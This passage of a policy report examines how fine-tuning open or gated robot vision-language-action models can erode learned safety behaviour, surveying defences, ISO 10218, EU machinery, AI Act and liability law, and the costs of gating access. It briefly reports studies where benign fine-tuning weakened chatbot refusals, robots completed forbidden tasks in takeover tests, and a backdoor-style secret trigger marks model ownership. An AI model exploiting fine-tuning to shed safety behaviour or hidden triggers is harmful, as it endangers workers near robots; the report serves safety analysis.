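The mask would let a robot provider release a model for anybody to download and study, while still requiring integrators to apply if they wanted to adapt it. But the mask is a file, so a recipient could pass it on. Once the packing firm had it, the firm could also train on any data it liked, and the provider would not see the result. Authorised users would get a model that adapts less well than an ordinary one, which is a serious handicap in a product that people choose for its adaptability.

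### Defences tried on robot policies

Most of the related defences that researchers have tried on VLAs address a problem other than harmful retraining. *ShieldVLA* (2026) changes the fine-tuning job itself. It trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid danger. The VLA learns to do the task better while the robot can, and learns to recover when the robot is near the limit. A vision-language model scores the safety of each situation against a written rubric, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Across five benchmarks, the method cut accumulated safety penalties by 57% on average compared with an earlier method, SafeVLA, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. A provider that runs the fine-tuning job could impose this method on every customer, but the model learns by acting, so it would probably need a simulation of each workstation.

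*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other ways to make fine-tuning less destructive. One is RETAIN, which merges the weights of the original and retrained models. In its simplest form, merging takes an average:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more of the original model's behaviour and less of the new skill. A firm with downloaded weights can lower $\alpha$ on its own computer in minutes, but this improves safety only if the original model had learned to stop.

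*VLA-Forget* (2026) presents a method for removing an unwanted behaviour from a model after training. In OpenVLA, such a behaviour can be spread across the parts that process images, connect them to language and choose actions, so correcting one part is often not enough. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method for their takeover tests, the robot still completed the forbidden task in 30.9% of episodes, compared with 1.3% with their own method. These figures were measured immediately after safety training, and the packing firm would need the same measurements after fine-tuning the model on its own 150 recordings.

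GuardVLA, from *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), marks a VLA's ownership in a way meant to survive later fine-tuning. It identifies a copied model by its response to a secret input, in this case a message hidden in images. The researchers report that the mark lasted through several kinds of fine-tuning and did not harm normal performance, but it can't show whether a copy is safe.

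It would be simpler for providers of open weights to fine-tune the model themselves before release, as their users will, and publish what happens to its safety behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that this is rare even for leading language models, and gives OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only known case in which a developer reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. For a robot model, fine-tuning on harmless data would be more informative. NVIDIA could fine-tune GR00T 2 on a dozen ordinary factory datasets and report how often the arms stop for a hand before and after. If the rate fell sharply in all twelve, the packing firm would know before its first recording that it had to supply the stopping behaviour some other way.

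## The integrator's duties under European law and robot standards

Factories used fences, light curtains and force limits to protect people from robot arms long before anyone trained robots to behave safely. These safeguards work the same way whatever the robot's program commands. This history supports the view that safety is a property of the finished robot and the responsibility of the firm that assembles it, and that a provider's release terms therefore matter much less than they seem to. If the packing firm's cell would be safe even with a VLA that output random commands, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning removed a learned stop.

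### What ISO 10218 asks of the packing firm

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. In Part 1, ISO (2025) treats the bare robot as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers its integration into a system for a specific application. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, explains that an application includes the robot, the gripper, the workpieces and the task program. Only the whole application can qualify as "collaborative", meaning suitable for work close to people. The fine-tuned VLA is presumably part of the task program, in which case every new checkpoint changes the application that the firm assessed.

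Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that Part 2 applies to anyone who does the work of integration, including a user who buys the equipment and puts it together. The packing firm would therefore be covered if it assembled its own cell. One requirement is a manual that explains the cell, its intended use and its range of motion.

Most of the work is risk assessment. The firm lists what could go wrong, such as a gripper trapping a hand against the carton, and estimates how likely and how serious each injury is. It then reduces the risk and assesses what remains. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-2:2025*, the standard also covers misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee. A colleague leaning over a barrier to straighten a carton is an obvious case.

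Where the firm relies on a control system to reduce a risk, it must show that the system is dependable enough. Engineers call this functional safety and grade it in performance levels. At level d, a safety function has less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The old edition required level d for all robot safety functions. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports that the new edition largely drops this rule and instead lists almost every conceivable safety function with a default level, which the designer can accept or replace through a comprehensive risk assessment.

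A learned stop could not realistically reach level d by testing alone. The $3/n$ bound from the dummy-hand test also works for hours of running, so the robot would have to run without a dangerous failure for

$$T\approx\frac{3}{10^{-6}\text{ per hour}}=3{,}000{,}000\text{ hours}$$

or about 340 years. Engineers rate an ordinary safety controller by calculation instead, using the known failure rates of its parts and duplicating circuits so that one fault does not disable the stop. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

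### What a low-level controller can and cannot prevent

Suppose the firm installs a light curtain that sends a stop signal 0.05 seconds after a hand breaks the beam, and the arms need another 0.3 seconds to brake. At 1.6 metres a second, a common design speed for an approaching person, the hand travels 0.56 metres in those 0.35 seconds. The curtain must stand at least that far from the arms, plus an allowance for how far a hand can reach through before the beam breaks. The firm can calculate this distance without knowing anything about the VLA.

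Without a barrier, the firm can limit how hard the arm hits. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 edition brings the rules for collaborative robots into the main standard. An earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, gave force limits for each part of the body and a formula for the greatest safe speed in a free collision:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}$$

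Here $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a hand, the specification gave 280 newtons, 75,000 newtons per metre and 0.6 kg. With an effective robot mass of 6 kg, the speed limit is about 1.4 metres a second. If the gripper can trap the hand against the bench, the force limit drops to 140 newtons, so the firm has to slow the arm or redesign the bench.

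Fine-tuning changes none of these numbers, and the firm could retrain the VLA repeatedly without changing the controller. But a heavier part raises $m_R$, and a sharp-edged part can cut somebody at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper.

The controller measures force, speed and position, but not what a bottle contains. If the firm started packing cleaning products, the arm could gently place a leaking bottle of bleach beside an acidic descaler, and the two could produce chlorine gas. The robot would have stayed within every limit, as it would when packing the battery with the split casing.

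ISO 10218 covers this hazard because workpieces are part of the application, so the firm must assess the bottle. The firm could install a barcode reader that blocks the gripper when bleach and acid are due for the same carton, or it could pack them on separate lines. These measures don't require a model with good judgment, but they do require the firm to know in advance what will arrive. Customers buy general-purpose robot models partly to handle objects that nobody listed beforehand.

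The traditional position is convincing for collisions in a fixed cell, where the firm can protect its staff whatever the VLA does. It becomes less convincing as the robot takes on a wider range of tasks, because safety then depends more on the VLA recognising what the robot is handling.

### The Machinery Regulation

In Europe, much of this responsibility is a legal duty. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Amendments in July 2026 left that date unchanged (IBF Solutions, *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*). If the packing firm starts using its cell before then, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies instead.

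The firm is the cell's manufacturer even if it never sells the cell, because the definition includes anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use. It must assess the risks, draw up technical documentation and keep it for ten years, declare that the cell complies and attach the CE mark. According to the preamble, the manufacturer must examine how the machine's components interact, and the assessment should remain solely the manufacturer's duty, so the firm cannot hand it to Google or NVIDIA.

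The integrator can simplify this task by following a recognised standard. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2* (2025) adopts Part 2 of ISO 10218 as a European standard. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard under the Regulation, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Several of those requirements apply directly to a robot with a learned model. Errors in the control logic or a lost network connection must not lead to hazardous situations, so a firm that uses a hosted planner needs a safe response to an outage. A machine may restart by itself after a stop only if this creates no hazard, so the firm could not let ER 2 restart the arms just because its camera no longer shows anybody. An emergency stop button must back up other safeguards and cannot replace them.

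The VLA probably falls outside the Regulation when a provider releases it separately. Software counts as a safety component if its supplier intends it for a safety function and supplies it independently, and the machine could work without it. A VLA that packs cartons isn't intended for a safety function, and the robot cannot work without it. A guard model that stops the arms when it detects a hand would fit the definition much better. Offering the guard model for free would not exempt its supplier, because the Regulation covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. The Regulation also has no general exemption for open-source safety components.

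### When a learned model provides the safety function

The European Union's list of products needing stricter assessment includes safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as such systems built into a machine. An independent assessment body must take part in assessing these products, whereas the firm can assess an ordinary packing cell itself.

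It is unclear whether this covers a model that a firm fine-tunes once and then leaves unchanged. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour and that the term has caused considerable debate. A narrow reading would cover a VLA only if it keeps learning while the robot works, while a broad reading would cover any VLA whose behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer.

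The packing firm can largely avoid this dispute by relying on its light curtain. If the curtain keeps hands away from the moving arms, the VLA provides no safety function and the stricter procedure does not apply to it. If the firm removes the curtain because its model has learned to stop, it may need an outside assessor. The technical file would also have to describe, where appropriate, the system's data, development, testing and limitations, much of which only the provider knows.

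A company that supplies a robot arm as partly completed machinery must give the firm assembly instructions and a declaration of the requirements the arm meets. The Regulation gives the firm no similar claim against the supplier of a VLA.

### Retraining a machine that already has its CE mark

Six months later, the firm fine-tunes the model on a new product. It needs a new conformity assessment if this is a "substantial modification". A software change can qualify, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as an added guard that forces a change to the safety control system.

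Three versions of the packing cell show how much depends on the original design.

1. The light curtain already protects everybody from the arms. The new checkpoint moves less predictably, but the curtain still works and the firm needs no new guard. This is probably not a substantial modification.

2. The firm sold the cell to a customer without a curtain, relying on a learned stop. The customer retrains the model in a way the firm never planned for, and the arms no longer stop for a hand. The cell now needs a curtain wired into its safety controls, so the customer has probably made a substantial modification and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

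3. The firm sold the same cell with instructions for retraining it. Since it foresaw the change, the customer's retraining may not be a substantial modification at all. But the firm had to include foreseen software changes in its own risk assessment, and it would have had to assess checkpoints that did not yet exist.

In the second case, the customer learns that it has become a manufacturer only by discovering that the arms no longer stop. The Regulation does not prescribe a behavioural test after every round of fine-tuning, so a customer who assumes that nothing has changed could overlook the duty.

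The machine must collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration and log the versions of its safety software for five years. An inspector could therefore tell that somebody had replaced the checkpoint, but not whether the replacement was more dangerous.

### What the AI Act gives the integrator

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, seems better suited to fine-tuning. Under Article 25, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system can become its legal provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) strengthened that article. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation.

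The packing firm would find this very useful. If Google knew that On-Device 2 often missed gloved hands, it would have to say so. But the same 2026 law removes most AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. Only a short list of articles still applies to high-risk systems in machines, and Article 25 is not on it, so the firm has no right to the information. It also has no such right if it keeps its VLA out of any safety function, because the system is then probably not high-risk.

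The change moves the technical requirements for AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes it as a late proposal that long remained contentious. The European Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that their effectiveness will depend on what the Commission writes. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. The list of rules to be reflected again omits Article 25, so integrators may still have no right to information from providers after 2028.

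Even where Article 25 applies, as it will for some medical robots, the first provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Google's bar on safety-critical uses might meet that condition. A separate rule requires suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will give, but it exempts tools and components that anyone can obtain under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

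### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The 2026 law did not suspend the separate rules for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as explained in its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The ER models write text, so they probably qualify. A VLA that outputs only motor commands does not meet the usual test, but the Commission could still treat it as general-purpose if it could perform a wide enough range of tasks.

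Somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Where the original figure is unknown, the law firm Freshfields reports that a third of $10^{23}$ serves as the threshold for a model without systemic risk. Even if these rules covered the packing firm's VLA, the firm would not come close. On a graphics card that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second, it would have to train for

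$$\frac{10^{23}/3}{10^{14}}\approx 3.3\times10^{8}\text{ seconds}$$

or more than ten years. The commercial law blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few current modifications are likely to reach the threshold.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of whether somebody has effectively built a new one, but it doesn't reliably show whether they have made the model less safe. Qi and colleagues weakened a chatbot's refusals by fine-tuning it with a single pass through an ordinary instruction dataset. A firm that crossed the compute threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data, which is much less demanding than testing whether the robot still stops.

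Under the rules, a provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to those who build the model into their systems. It must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, acceptable uses, integration and training data. The packing firm could expect this documentation for ER 2, but probably not for On-Device 2, the model it retrains.

Providers of free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from supplying this documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and usage information and do not charge for the model. The licence must also allow free use, modification and distribution, so it is debatable whether a licence with terms like NVIDIA's guardrail clause qualifies. The exemption is based on the assumption that an open release already provides much of the information. This is only partly true for robot weights, because the packing firm could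 inspect all three billion of GR00T's parameters without learning how often the model fails to detect a hand.

### Who pays after an injury

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI models, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

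If the packing firm sells its cell and the arms crush a customer's hand, the firm is liable as the manufacturer of the finished robot. The model provider may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The provider would probably reply that the model was sound when released and that the defect came from the firm's fine-tuning or design. The before-and-after test that providers rarely publish would then be important evidence, and the firm would have a stronger case if it had kept results for the original model.

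Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive when its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a VLA for other researchers is therefore probably safe from such claims. The packing firm would still be liable for a robot that contained the university's model, so if it chooses a free component, it may have to pay all the compensation itself.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. It charges nothing for GR00T's weights, but it sells products that run such models. The Directive's preamble also treats software as commercial if the supplier receives personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. NVIDIA collects contact details before users can download Cosmos-Reason2-2B, so a court might have to determine how it uses them.

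A contract cannot take away the injured person's claim, so NVIDIA's licence term on third-party claims would only help it recover the money from the packing firm afterwards.

The Directive gives the firm no right to demand tests before an accident. Afterwards, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence once an injured person has presented a plausible claim. It can also presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A missing risk assessment under the Machinery Regulation could therefore make a claim for damages easier to win.

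Liability may also discourage the checks that would make fine-tuning safer. A company remains responsible for defects that arise from software updates while the product is under its control. A provider that hosts the model, approves each checkpoint and sends out updates has more control, and probably more liability, than one that releases the weights and has no further contact with users. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the provider to stay out of the integrator's testing.

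### Legal duties compared with a licence condition

The sample licence condition for robot models would have required a hand-in-workspace test after every round of fine-tuning. The Machinery Regulation has a similar aim but uses a different method.

| | Sample licence condition | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The licensee, and later recipients if the terms reach them | Manufacturers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine |
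| Required performance | The arms stop in at least 190 of 200 trials | No figure; depends on the risk assessment |
| After retraining | Repeat the test every time | New assessment if the modification is substantial |
| Records | Video of the trials for five years | Technical file for ten years |
| Who can ask for them | The provider | National authorities |
| If the robot is unsafe | Out of service within 24 hours of notice | Immediate correction, withdrawal or recall, as appropriate |

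The law is easier to enforce than a licence. It binds customers who have never seen the licence, national authorities can act without proving a financial loss, and its penalties do not depend on the licence's remedies. It also covers the whole robot cell, including faults a model provider would not know about, such as a badly placed curtain.

The licence condition is more precise because it specifies a behaviour and a pass mark, and it applies even when the firm believes nothing important has changed. It also gets information back to the provider. Under the Regulation, a manufacturer that finds its machine dangerous must inform the authorities, but it has no express duty to tell the company that trained the model. Twenty integrators could each discover that the same VLA fails to detect hands in dim light without the provider hearing from any of them.

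European law therefore makes release terms matter less for who is responsible and more for what information the integrator can get. The packing firm is responsible for the robot whether it uses Google's gated model or a file from Hugging Face. It mostly needs a contract to find out how the original model behaved or to have the provider test the retrained one. A trusted tester can at least ask Google for such a term, while somebody who downloads π0.5 has nobody to negotiate with.

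### Laboratories, hobbyists and other countries

The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. An experimental arm that a university builds for one project fits this description, but a commercial Franka arm that stays in the laboratory for years fits it much less well, even if researchers use it only for research. Workplace safety law still protects staff when the exclusion applies, but the exclusion matters because laboratories often retrain models and try untested behaviours.

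Hobbyists get a narrower exemption. A non-professional who substantially modifies a machine for personal use does not take on the manufacturer's duties, and so could retrain a bought robot at home without a new assessment. Someone who builds an SO101 arm from parts may still have those duties, because the definition of a manufacturer includes people who make machines for their own use, though an inspector seems unlikely to ask for the technical file.

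ISO 10218 also has gaps. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although designers can borrow its principles. Standards Australia's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) lists medical, military and law-enforcement robots among the uses that Part 2 excludes. A laundry-folding robot in a home, the kind of robot most likely to encounter an unlisted hazard such as a bottle of bleach, would need other standards.

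Outside Europe, the same weights can run under quite different rules. Control Design reported that work was under way to adopt the new ISO 10218 in the United States and Canada, so a careful American integrator would do much of the same risk assessment. But the United States has no equivalent of the CE mark that every industrial robot must carry before use in Europe. American employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards, and inspectors often apply it after somebody has been hurt. A provider's licence comes with the weights in every country, though the provider would struggle to enforce it anywhere.

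## What gating costs researchers, integrators and adoption

A provider can screen recordings, run the training or test the finished checkpoint only if it keeps some control over access. Under that control, the packing firm faces delays, loses confidentiality and depends on the provider. Gating also limits safety researchers, who can study a model only as far as its provider allows.

### Downloads and derivatives

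Public activity around open robot models has grown fast. Hugging Face (2026) counted 26,991 robotics datasets on its site in 2025, up from 1,145 in 2024, which made robotics its largest dataset category. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot format by September 2025. On GitHub, 14,100 users had starred openpi and 2,500 had made their own copies of its code by October 2026, according to Star History's *Physical-Intelligence/openpi*.

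Figures for individual models are less complete. Hugging Face's pages for *π₀ (Pi0) (LeRobot)* and *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, and a copy of its SmolVLA page, give figures for both downloads and published fine-tunes. Its OpenVLA page gives only downloads. For GR00T, Mixpeek's *GR00T-N1.6-3B* gives downloads for the older version, and robocurve's *GR00T N1.7*, the page for one derivative, lists how many other derivatives existed.

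| Model | Downloads in a month | Published fine-tunes | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | about 318,000 | Not given | Mid-2025 |
| GR00T N1.6 | about 34,000 | Not given | Undated |
| π0 | 26,860 | 49 | Undated |
| SmolVLA | 25,344 | 631 | September 2025 |
| π0.5 | 21,342 | 328 | Undated |
| GR00T N1.7 | Not given | 71 | July 2026 |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device | No public download | No public list | |

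Research on fine-tuning closed robot models has also lagged behind VLA research in general. In *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, Reuss (2025) used a keyword search to count submissions about VLA models to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that they rose from one to nine to 164 in successive years. Yet in July 2026, thirteen months after Google opened its trusted tester programme, *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) still described itself as one of the first studies of adapting a closed robot model through its provider's fine-tuning service. Most other public work on Google's VLAs seems to come from Google.

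The download counts are a poor guide to who uses these models. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the figures for small models. It also reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a monthly count depends heavily on its timing. π0 had more downloads than π0.5 but less than a sixth as many fine-tunes. openpi fetches its checkpoints from Physical Intelligence's own servers, so the counts probably miss most of its users.

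A published fine-tune can also be weak evidence of adoption. The developer of robocurve's derivative compared its predictions with recorded movements but reported no tests on a real robot. SmolVLA, the smallest model in the table, has the most derivatives. It suits cheap arms such as the SO-101, which costs about €225, and more than half the datasets that Cadene and colleagues counted came from that arm and its predecessor. The table therefore reflects use by hobbyists and laboratories more than use by factories.

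The packing firm would have no reason to publish its checkpoint, so these counts would miss it. They also leave out Physical Intelligence's work with Ultra and Google's trial at Mercedes-Benz. A gated model that runs ten factories could matter more than an open one with 600 hobby derivatives. The public figures therefore show that gating reduces visible community activity around Google's models, but not how many paying users Google has lost.

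### How much better the gated model is

An integrator that can't get into Google's programme may have to use a weaker model. Chen and colleagues recorded two hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They used Google's service to fine-tune the first On-Device model on these recordings, and fine-tuned π0.5 on the same recordings themselves. Two further rounds added the robot's own attempts to the training data. They measured each success rate over 100 trials.

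| Task | On-Device, first round | On-Device, after two more | π0.5, first round | π0.5, after two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing an object in a box | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Inserting a bottle in a carrier | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Passing a plate between hands | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

For a firm that packs boxes, this is the difference between 7 and 41 failures per hundred attempts. The researchers also changed π0.5's architecture to feed feedback on the robot's attempts directly into the network, a change Google's service doesn't allow for On-Device. π0.5 still did much worse, so having the weights did not make up for starting from a weaker model.

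Two of the study's ten authors work at Google DeepMind, and the study includes only one open model, trained with its default settings. Runway's Praxis-1 has since beaten π0.5 on another benchmark, and NVIDIA plans to release GR00T 2's weights this month. The gap between On-Device and the best open model may already be smaller. Still, this evidence suggests that Google's access restrictions keep most integrators from using a valuable model.

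### Recordings, waiting and dependence

Uploading recordings of 150 packings would give Google video of the firm's staff, its factory layout and its customers' parts. If one of those parts belongs to an unreleased product, the firm's agreement with that customer may forbid the upload. The firm could fine-tune GR00T or π0.5 on site, without uploading the recordings.

The later rounds in the CLIFT study would require the packing firm to share much more. Each round used 100 of the robot's own attempts per task, including failures, so the firm would be sending Google a continuing record of failures on its line. The firm would want a written commitment on how long Google will keep the data and whether it will train other models on it, as Physical Intelligence did with Weave's laundry recordings.

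Delay is a simpler problem. Google's waitlist form requires only a few details, but the product page gives no timetable for access. If the packing firm is bidding for a contract that starts in March, it can't promise a robot that depends on Google's approval, whereas it could download GR00T the same afternoon.

After admission, the firm still needs the service every time its products change. Chen and colleagues report that Google's service starts each submission from the base model instead of continuing from the previous checkpoint. If Google stops offering that base model, the firm has to move to a newer one and repeat its tests, even to add one new part. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service suggests that a provider may not keep such a service running for as long as a factory keeps its machines.

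A sensible firm would keep an open model as a backup. It can train that model on the same demonstrations it uses for Google's, just as the CLIFT study trained both models on the same two hours of recordings. A backup π0.5 might pack only 59% of boxes at first, but with someone correcting its mistakes, that may be better than an idle line.

The firm could improve the spare model by training it on recordings of On-Device at work. However, Google's terms for the Gemini API reportedly ban building competing models, and if the tester agreement has a similar clause, the firm may have to leave recordings of On-Device packing successfully out of the spare's training data.

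### Eighteen days in June

A government can also end access against the wishes of both the provider and the customer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

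Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time. The department first let specific trusted partners use the models again, then withdrew the order on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards and planned to restore access the next day.

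Customers could hardly have predicted this from the models' capabilities. In June, Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking capabilities. By October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) was describing the wider arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

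The order concerned general-purpose models that had raised security concerns, and nothing suggests that the department is considering robot models. A similar order against a robot model would affect integrators differently depending on how they had obtained it. A factory in Poland that ran its arms through Physical Intelligence's hosted service would lose about twelve working days. One that had downloaded a fine-tuned On-Device checkpoint could keep packing but couldn't have the model retrained for a new part. A factory running GR00T on its own computers could keep packing and retrain the model.

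Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of hosted models like Mythos never leave the United States, and users abroad get only access to the models' abilities. That access is easy to cut off. A government could also forbid a factory to use weights it has already downloaded, but to enforce the ban it would first have to identify the factory.

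Selected partners regained access before everyone else. If access to a robot model were restored in the same order, a carmaker would probably get it back before the packing firm.

### What outsiders can study

Nearly all the outside evidence on fine-tuning and robot safety comes from models that researchers could download. The *HazardArena* team, Jang and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all fine-tuned such models without asking the provider. Anyone with the hardware can repeat their work.

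Some research also requires access to a model's internals. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, 2026), presented at an ICLR workshop in April, studies the internal mechanisms of VLA models. The SAFE monitor needs the same kind of access because it predicts failures from a VLA's internal state. Google's service gave Chen and colleagues no weights, gradients, training losses or action probabilities.

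Comparing a model before and after training can also reveal losses nobody was looking for. For example, Princeton's AI blog reports that the forgetting Hancock and colleagues studied also affects tasks in several languages. That could become a safety problem on a factory floor if a worker shouts "stop" in Polish.

Outsiders can still do a surprising amount with a fine-tuning service. The CLIFT study found a way for On-Device to learn from its own mistakes using only training examples.

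1. A person watched 100 pairs of recordings and chose the better one in each, considering smoothness and safe contact as well as success.

2. GPT-5.5 proposed twelve sets of frame-by-frame scores for each recording, and the researchers kept the sets that agreed best with the person's choices. They used these to train a smaller scoring model.

3. The robot attempted each task 100 times. For each chunk of movement, starting at time $t_i$, the researchers added up the scores $R$ over the next $H$ steps, giving later steps less weight through a discount $\gamma$ below 1:

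$$G_i=\sum_{t=t_i}^{t_i+H}\gamma^{\,t-t_i}R(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the cameras saw at step $t$.

4. They compared each chunk with others that began from a similar-looking scene. The top 30% got a "positive" label and the rest a "negative" one.

5. They sent Google the labelled chunks together with the original demonstrations. At work, the retrained robot always received the "positive" label, which steered it towards the better movements.

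The scoring instructions list "hard failures" that set a frame's score to zero. The packing firm could add "arm moving while a hand is in the carton" to that list to train the robot to stop, without needing access to the weights. The study measured task success and didn't test this. Collecting the data would require staging the hazard many times with a dummy hand.

The method would also complicate a provider's screening. It works partly because the training data includes bad movements labelled as bad, so a filter that rejected every dangerous-looking movement would remove some of the most useful examples. The trained model has also learned what the "negative" label means, so a settings mistake that sent that label could presumably make the robot choose its worse movements.

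### Granting researchers separate access

Google could keep On-Device gated for customers and still admit safety researchers. It already does something like this for language models. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, a small set of outside groups had several weeks to test Gemini 2.5 Pro. They designed their methods independently of Google's internal evaluations and gave Google their findings and raw data.

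The example also shows the limits of such access. The groups could send the model inputs and read its outputs but couldn't inspect its internals. They tested an early version, not the final one. Google hadn't arranged outside testing for the smaller Flash models.

For Google's robot models, the nearest public equivalent is the CLIFT study, which had Google co-authors and measured performance. A safety version would let a laboratory test the original On-Device model, submit 150 harmless recordings for fine-tuning, test the fine-tuned model and publish without Google's permission. This seems quite feasible, since Google already runs the training jobs and could offer a simulator to laboratories without a suitable robot. It would answer much of the objection about research. But Google would still choose which laboratories take part, and a sceptical laboratory outside the programme couldn't check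 the results.

Gating also affects which models researchers study. Reuss describes a 2025 demonstration in which Google's VLA attempted a wide range of new tasks with arbitrary objects and loosely worded requests. Reuss's own model was nowhere near that robust, even though it held the best scores on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark. Semantic hazards also turn up with unfamiliar objects and loose wording, so factories may rely most on the judgment of a model that outsiders have little access to.

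### When a refused applicant downloads something else

Suppose Google turns the packing firm away because its safety plan is weak. The firm can give up, or it can fine-tune π0.5 with the same weak plan. Let $r_G$ be the expected number of injuries a year if the firm had used Google's model, $r_O$ the number if it uses the open one, and $q$ the chance that it switches. The refusal reduces injuries only if

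$$q\,r_O<r_G$$

If the gated and open models are equally risky, refusing a firm can't increase the risk, but it reduces it only slightly when $q$, the share of refused firms that switch to the open model, is close to 1. If the open model is one and a half times as risky, refusals increase the overall risk once more than two-thirds of refused firms switch.

An open model could well be riskier in this setting because it fails more often. In the CLIFT study's first round, π0.5 failed to pack the box about six times as often as On-Device. If each failure brings someone to the cell to pick up a dropped part, people would reach near the arms about six times as often. But the firm might decide that a robot that fails this often isn't worth installing, or put it behind a fence.

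Evidence on how readily firms switch comes mostly from language models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its site over the past year.

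None of those examples is a factory running a Chinese robot model. For robots, the evidence shows supply and interest more than deployment. LingBot-VA, one of the LingBot models from Robbyant's owner, Ant Group, joined the LeRobot library in the same update as GR00T N1.7, according to topicqueue's *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T*. AI World counted about 7.6 million downloads of robotics datasets from Shanghai AI Lab and about 450,000 from AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. The CLIFT study also depended on Chinese technology, using a Unitree humanoid and a retrained copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as its scoring model.

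An integrator that wants to avoid Chinese models can still choose GR00T, π0.5, SmolVLA or Praxis-1. So for ordinary packing, Google's gate alone probably prevents few injuries by keeping firms out. Google could prevent more by screening the data and testing the checkpoints of the firms it lets in.

Gating has more effect on tasks that open models can't yet do. A firm that wants a humanoid to pass plates between its hands gains little from an open model that succeeds 5% of the time. On such tasks, Google has some time before an open model catches up.

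The House chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommended building up American open models, which is in tension with gating. If American providers all withheld their best robot weights for safety reasons, integrators that need downloadable weights would have more reason to use Chinese models.

### The case for opening in stages

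A provider can remove a gate later but can't take back weights it has published. This is the best argument for Google's approach, and it is strongest when nobody yet knows how to test the model.

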